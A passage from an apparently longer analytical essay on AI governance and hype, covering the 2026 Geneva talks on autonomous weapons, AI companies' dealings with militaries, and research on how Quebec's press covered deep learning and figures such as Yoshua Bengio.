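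The British campaign group Article 36 had put the term "meaningful human control" into circulation in 2013. It gave governments that wouldn't discuss a ban something else to discuss. Anyone who accepts the term has agreed that some autonomy is fine, and the argument moves on to how much control is enough. A person might approve every strike, or approve only a type of target, an area and a time limit, and let the weapon operate within those limits. Or they might only be able to call off an attack, which is little use if the attack takes two seconds. The term doesn't specify which of these forms of human control is enough.

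So using the term can shift the debate from whether to have these weapons to how to design them. But the Canadian researchers used it to say what governments should ban, and a treaty that required a person to approve each target would rule out a lot. The US military's preferred phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is looser, because the appropriate level could be very low in some situations.

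### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on binding rules.

The treaty's review conference in November was the last good chance to meet it. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted negotiators to finish a treaty within a year. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the US then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc reports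 that, according to EU diplomats, the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, tracks changes to the draft text almost hour by hour. He works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, so he isn't neutral, but he reports specific changes in wording. Early in the week, most states supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

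The UN talks on autonomous weapons had run into overtime by Friday evening, and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). At about two in the morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

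Governments are literally renegotiating norms here. A mandate to "codify" existing law assumes that the law already covers these weapons, and therefore that some uses of them are lawful, whereas a mandate to negotiate prohibitions leaves open whether the weapons should exist. Government experts will report back in 2028 on an instrument that may not be legally binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners were far less pleased. They say armed forces have already used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. If so, two more years of talks will probably help the states that are building these drones. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare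 Command in October, a month before the conference.

### AI companies and armed forces

AI companies and their staff have had similar arguments with the military. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025.

A year later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. He didn't say that the weapons were wrong in principle, and he said Anthropic had offered to help with research to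 make the models more reliable.

That refusal was costly, and it had practical consequences that signing a declaration doesn't. But an objection based on reliability no longer applies once the models are good enough, while the objection based on dignity still does.

### How far the comparison goes

Facebook's promoters and the opponents of a weapons treaty both answered objections of principle by giving experts work to do and pointing to a later date. Zuckerberg's date was five to ten years away, and the date in Geneva is 2028. No one is obliged to stop at either date if the results are disappointing.

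The two cases are less alike in who was speaking. Zuckerberg was one executive answering for a company he controlled, so he could carry out his promises and, in 2025, reverse some of them. The senators mostly asked questions. In Geneva, nobody could speak for all the participants, because over a hundred governments, the Red Cross and the campaigners had their own definitions of the problem and their own draft solutions.

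The idea that promoters of AI take in criticism and adjust also fits Facebook better than the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Zuckerberg apologised, hired reviewers and rebuilt his systems because he was worried about users, advertisers and possible legislation. Russia had little need to persuade anyone in Geneva. Because decisions required consensus, it could reject certain words until the other states removed them. Under majority voting, the same speeches would probably have ended in treaty negotiations, so the voting rule explains more of this outcome than the rhetoric does.

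## How did researchers, officials and journalists present deep learning in Quebec?

In other work, Roberge and several colleagues have studied AI hype in Quebec and the rest of Canada. Hype is publicity that raises expectations of a technology with little explanation of how it works. Hype in this sense can turn out to be right, as some of what Quebecers heard about AI in the 2010s did.

### A revolution, its leader and C$100 million

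For their 2019 chapter, *Deep Learning's Governmentality*, Roberge and colleagues followed Montreal's AI scene from 2016 to 2018. They interviewed 12 machine learning specialists and four science journalists, and gathered more than 400 articles from local newspapers and monthlies.

Roberge, Senneville and Morin noticed that talk of an "AI revolution" in the French-language press grew along with Bengio's standing as its leader, and that local institutions acted very quickly once the hype grew. Quebec's economy minister, Dominique Anglade, said her government would not "sprinkle" public investment. The government appointed an advisory committee and then created an AI cluster with an initial C$100 million, 80 per cent of which went to Mila. The cluster's leaders were the head of the Université de Montréal, where Bengio is a professor, and the businessman Pierre Boivin, who became chair of Mila's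 board several months later.

Roberge and colleagues call these links correlations, and their evidence supports no stronger claim. The technical success of deep learning could have brought both the publicity and the money. Some public money also came long before the publicity, through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funded deep learning research when the technique was unfashionable. Roberge and colleagues' complaint about the small circle of decision-makers is stronger, because even if Mila was the best place for the money, people this close to it were poorly placed to judge that.

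Most of the specialists they interviewed held similar views, but two or three were critical. A computer scientist who worked in health care said that funders were "betting on a single number at the casino roulette", and that other promising approaches would lose out. At least two others, at public universities, said they had hardly any graduate students left. Another scientist said the "open science" that supposedly united companies and universities was "just fake", because companies "share the algorithm but not the data", which left him with nothing he could use.

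The bet on deep learning has since succeeded, as it is behind nearly all of AI's later progress. That doesn't show that betting so much on it was wise in 2017, when nobody could be sure. Researchers who are losing money and students also have reasons of their own to dislike a funding policy. A dozen interviews can't show how common their view was, but they do show that Montreal's scientists agreed less than the newspapers suggested.

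Roberge and colleagues worried most about the mixing of public and private interests. Professors kept their university posts while working part-time for Google, DeepMind or Facebook. In January 2019 Mila moved into a converted textile factory that already housed Element AI, a start-up Bengio had co-founded, as well as AI teams from a bank and a military contractor. Element AI welcomed Mila on Facebook with a photo of Bengio and the words "see you in the stairwell". Dual posts gave professors access to computing power and data that universities couldn't match. They also made it hard to tell whose interests a professor represented in public, including in newspaper interviews.

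### Why journalists kept calling the same people

In the 2023 report *Entraîner l'actualité* (*Training the News* in English), Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues examined Canadian press coverage of AI from 2012 to 2021. Roberge directed the project with Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia University. The team collected 7,244 articles from *La Presse* and *Le Devoir* in French and the *Globe and Mail*, the *Toronto Star* and *Maclean's* in English. The team used software to sort the articles by topic and count the names in them. It also interviewed 14 journalists, nine of whom lived in Quebec and only one of whom was a woman.

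The corpus is noisy because the search also picked up articles about iA Financial Group, an insurer, and a batch of junior hockey reports that a program had written for the *Toronto Star*, but the main results are clear enough. Nearly 45 per cent of the French articles ran in the business pages (the English ones lacked the necessary data). Computer scientists were the main experts. Bengio appears in 344 articles and Geoffrey Hinton in 117, while Stephen Hawking, the most frequently mentioned critic, appears in 63. The Terminator is mentioned 79 times, and Yves Gingras, a Montreal historian of science and a harsh critic of the AI boom, is mentioned eight times.

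Bengio seems far more dominant in the 2019 chapter, though the wording is ambiguous. Roberge and colleagues write that "its name" appears in 126 of 161 articles on AI developments in *La Presse* between May 2016 and July 2017. "Its" could refer to Bengio or to Montreal's AI "ecosystem", since they had just mentioned both. Bengio is more likely, because French uses the same word for "his" and "its". Dandurand and colleagues also take it to mean Bengio, but they give the figure as 93 per cent, whereas 126 out of 161 is 78 per cent.

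Both percentages are far higher than in the larger corpus, where Bengio's 344 articles make up about 5 per cent of the total. Even if all 344 had appeared in *La Presse*, they would be only 15 per cent of its articles. Differences between the samples probably explain most of the gap. The earlier sample covers little more than a year, when Quebec's AI boom was big news, whereas the later search returned almost anything that mentioned an algorithm. So although Bengio didn't dominate the decade's writing about AI, he may well have dominated news about the boom.

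Dandurand and colleagues explain the choice of experts by treating journalism as translation in Callon's sense: a journalist reshapes a scientist's meaning while conveying it to readers. To do this well, the journalist needs what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about a field without being able to practise it. A journalist who lacks it can't challenge what a scientist says.

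Technical knowledge of deep learning is hard to acquire. One journalist recalled being the only reporter at Bengio's university lectures. Bengio zoomed in on a picture until the pixels showed, to explain how a computer tells a meaningless dot from a dog hair. The students loved it, but the journalist found it far too "geek" for the public. Reporters therefore mostly wrote about what AI would do, and relied on computer scientists to tell them. One reporter told Dandurand and colleagues that nobody was better placed to explain AI than the person building it.

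Money also affected whom journalists called. A freelancer told the team that he would get C$200 for a 1,000-word column and spend two days on it, so he called people he already knew, who would pick up the phone. He pointed out that the four researchers on the call with him would spend months on the same question. In Callon's study, the scallop researchers worked hard to make everyone depend on them. Quebec's AI scientists needed much less effort, because deadlines already led journalists to rely on them.

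Dandurand and colleagues recommend that newsrooms quote a wider range of experts, and they planned a database of social scientists who study AI. The advice is sensible, but as social scientists they have an interest in who gets quoted and funded, just as Bengio has an interest in AI's success. Roberge, who has criticized how Quebec has funded AI, now co-holds a Quebec research chair on AI and digital technology in French, according to *Sciences et dissonances*, a later report from the same project. These interests are a reason for more caution about judgments, such as which articles are "uncritical", but not a reason to doubt the counts.

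### Freezing out

Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *Freezing out*, use the same interviews and newspapers to explain why such a disruptive technology caused so little argument in the press. They define freezing out as "processes of translation that cool down debates over the merits of technology". The normal work of journalists, scientists, entrepreneurs and officials promotes Canada's AI industry without anyone having to suppress debate.

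In one interview, a journalist described how an editor, after two years of hearing about AI's small miracles from companies such as Element AI, assigned him and two colleagues to find factories in Quebec that were using it. They found almost nothing, and he said they had been misled. A small company had assured him that its system was ready to run the whole production line at the push of a button, but it wasn't ready when he visited, and it still wasn't in 2021. He set the story aside, hoping that the company would eventually succeed, because an AI system that didn't work wasn't news. When the article finally appeared, the failures were in the last section.

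Roberge, Senneville and Morin argue that the focus on ethics also made the debate less heated. The journalists said that AI ethics had received plenty of coverage, and one thought it had perhaps received too much. Ethics became the main form of criticism, and much of its vocabulary came from the Montreal Declaration. A journalist could raise an ethical worry about a product without asking whether the state should be paying for it or whether a law should restrict it. This suits companies that prefer voluntary principles to legislation.

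But some controversies stayed hot. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition tool from social media photos, stopped operating in Canada during an investigation by the federal privacy commissioner. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, gave up its plan for a "smart" district in Toronto in 2020 after residents organised against it. In *Le Devoir*, the law professor Pierre Trudel repeatedly called for stronger privacy law. Dandurand and colleagues argue that such episodes were brief and left the general enthusiasm intact. Blottiere, who used the same 14 interviews, instead describes a gradual shift from early coverage in which AI was mainly a catchword to a readjustment as failures came to light.

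People may say little about a topic because they agree about it, so to show that debate was frozen, researchers need a dispute that existed elsewhere but didn't reach the news. Their best example is public funding, where Jim Balsillie, the former co-head of BlackBerry, had questioned Canada's AI strategy, yet none of the 14 journalists raised the close ties between universities, companies and governments as a democratic issue. Health care is a weaker example, because the journalists saw AI there as uncontroversial on the grounds that finding tumours earlier is good, and most people would accept that if it works.

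Heavy reliance on industry and government is not peculiar to Quebec, though the fame of a few local scientists may be. Researchers who analysed 13,795 articles from nine French national newspapers, published between 2012 and mid-2022, found that technology companies, manufacturers and politicians dominated the coverage. Critics formed one small group around the left-wing newspaper *L'Humanité*, a trade union, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee. Coverage peaked in 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron announced an AI strategy.

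American newspapers were more careful. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied three leading dailies in the year before the generative AI boom and found mostly cautious coverage that focused more on everyday uses than speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. This supports the Canadian researchers' advice about sources, but also suggests that newspapers don't inevitably produce hype.

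All three press studies end before ChatGPT made AI a daily subject. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (2024) concludes from the wider research that industry sources still tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often take their claims at face value. Outside the newsroom, the argument has become louder, and it would be hard to call AI a cold controversy now. For example, McKelvey et al. (2024) describe how testers of an OpenAI product leaked it in protest before its launch.

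### What came true?

Quebecers heard promises about what AI would be able to do, what society would gain from it and what Quebec would earn. AI could develop the promised abilities without bringing the promised benefits to society or income to Quebec.

Many early predictions about AI's abilities were wrong, at least about timing. In 2016 *Le Devoir* described robots that would replace human workers by 2020, and Elon Musk said that self-driving cars would be on the roads in 2018. A journalist who had seen such predictions fail had good reason to be sceptical in 2021.

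Since then, AI has improved faster than almost anyone expected. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which was enough for a gold medal.

Results like these came years after most of the Quebec coverage, so they don't justify a headline from 2016. But they count against the suspicion that talk of a technological revolution was mostly empty. In 2021 two contributors to the *Globe and Mail* wrote that AI would soon power nearly every human interaction with technology. Dandurand and colleagues objected that this had no basis in reality and that the writers gave no evidence for it. They were right about the lack of evidence, but the prediction has held up better than their objection. They themselves used DeepL, a neural network translator, to translate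 their report from English into French, and then corrected the result.

Their view of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development has held up less well. Bengio signed it and warned that AI could destabilise democracy. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, write that the letter and its coverage framed the debate around "alarmist visions" of a distant future, and that the letter itself was partly about "hyping up responsible AI". They have a point that newspapers can report a possible catastrophe while neglecting workers whom AI companies exploit today. But that future looks much less distant now. If both Bengio's praise and his warnings count as hype, it's hard to see what he could have said about AI's future that wouldn't.

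AI's benefits to society depend on more than its capabilities. A model may detect tumours very well and still help few patients if hospitals don't buy it or doctors don't trust it. In 2020, while promoting Mila's Covid-19 app in the media, Bengio said it would have little effect unless about half the population downloaded it. Canada used a different app. Similarly, automation can make an economy richer without raising wages.

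Officials are still making this promise. The federal government's June 2026 strategy says that if the country is to thrive in the era of AI, "Canadians need to trust in its promise". The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Think twice* objects that the government gives little evidence that AI will necessarily change society for the better. AI's progress since 2021 makes both large benefits and large harms more plausible, but it doesn't show who will benefit.

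The promise to Quebec has the weakest support. Element AI raised record amounts of venture capital without a proper product on the market, and the press presented it as a rival to Google and Facebook. ServiceNow, an American software company, bought it in 2020. Roberge and colleagues had warned the year before that value created with public money tends to leave the public domain, and the sale fits that warning well. Some of the staff and knowledge may have stayed in Montreal, but any future profits belong to ServiceNow's shareholders. AI did very well without Element AI, so the company's failure is little evidence about the technology itself.

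Evidence on wider returns is thin and not very encouraging. In 2022, *La Presse* reported that only 6 per cent of Quebec companies were using AI. One of its columnists concluded that companies should adopt AI faster, though the low figure could equally mean that AI was hard to use. The federal government had put C$230 million into Scale AI, a Montreal-based consortium that promotes AI in supply chains. In late 2020 the Parliamentary Budget Officer found that the government had set no measurable indicators for the programme's effect on productivity or new products, and so couldn't say whether it was speeding up innovation.

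Forum IA Québec, which the provincial government created to promote AI, commissioned a ranking that placed Quebec among the world's leaders. Mahdi Khelfaoui, an expert in measuring scientific research, examined the indicators and found them invalid or absurd. Quebec scored well on government strategy, for example, partly because its governments had spent so much.

The 6 per cent figure dates from before the generative AI boom, and many more companies in Quebec probably use AI now. But if most of them buy it from American companies, the increase supports what promoters said about AI more than what they said about Quebec.
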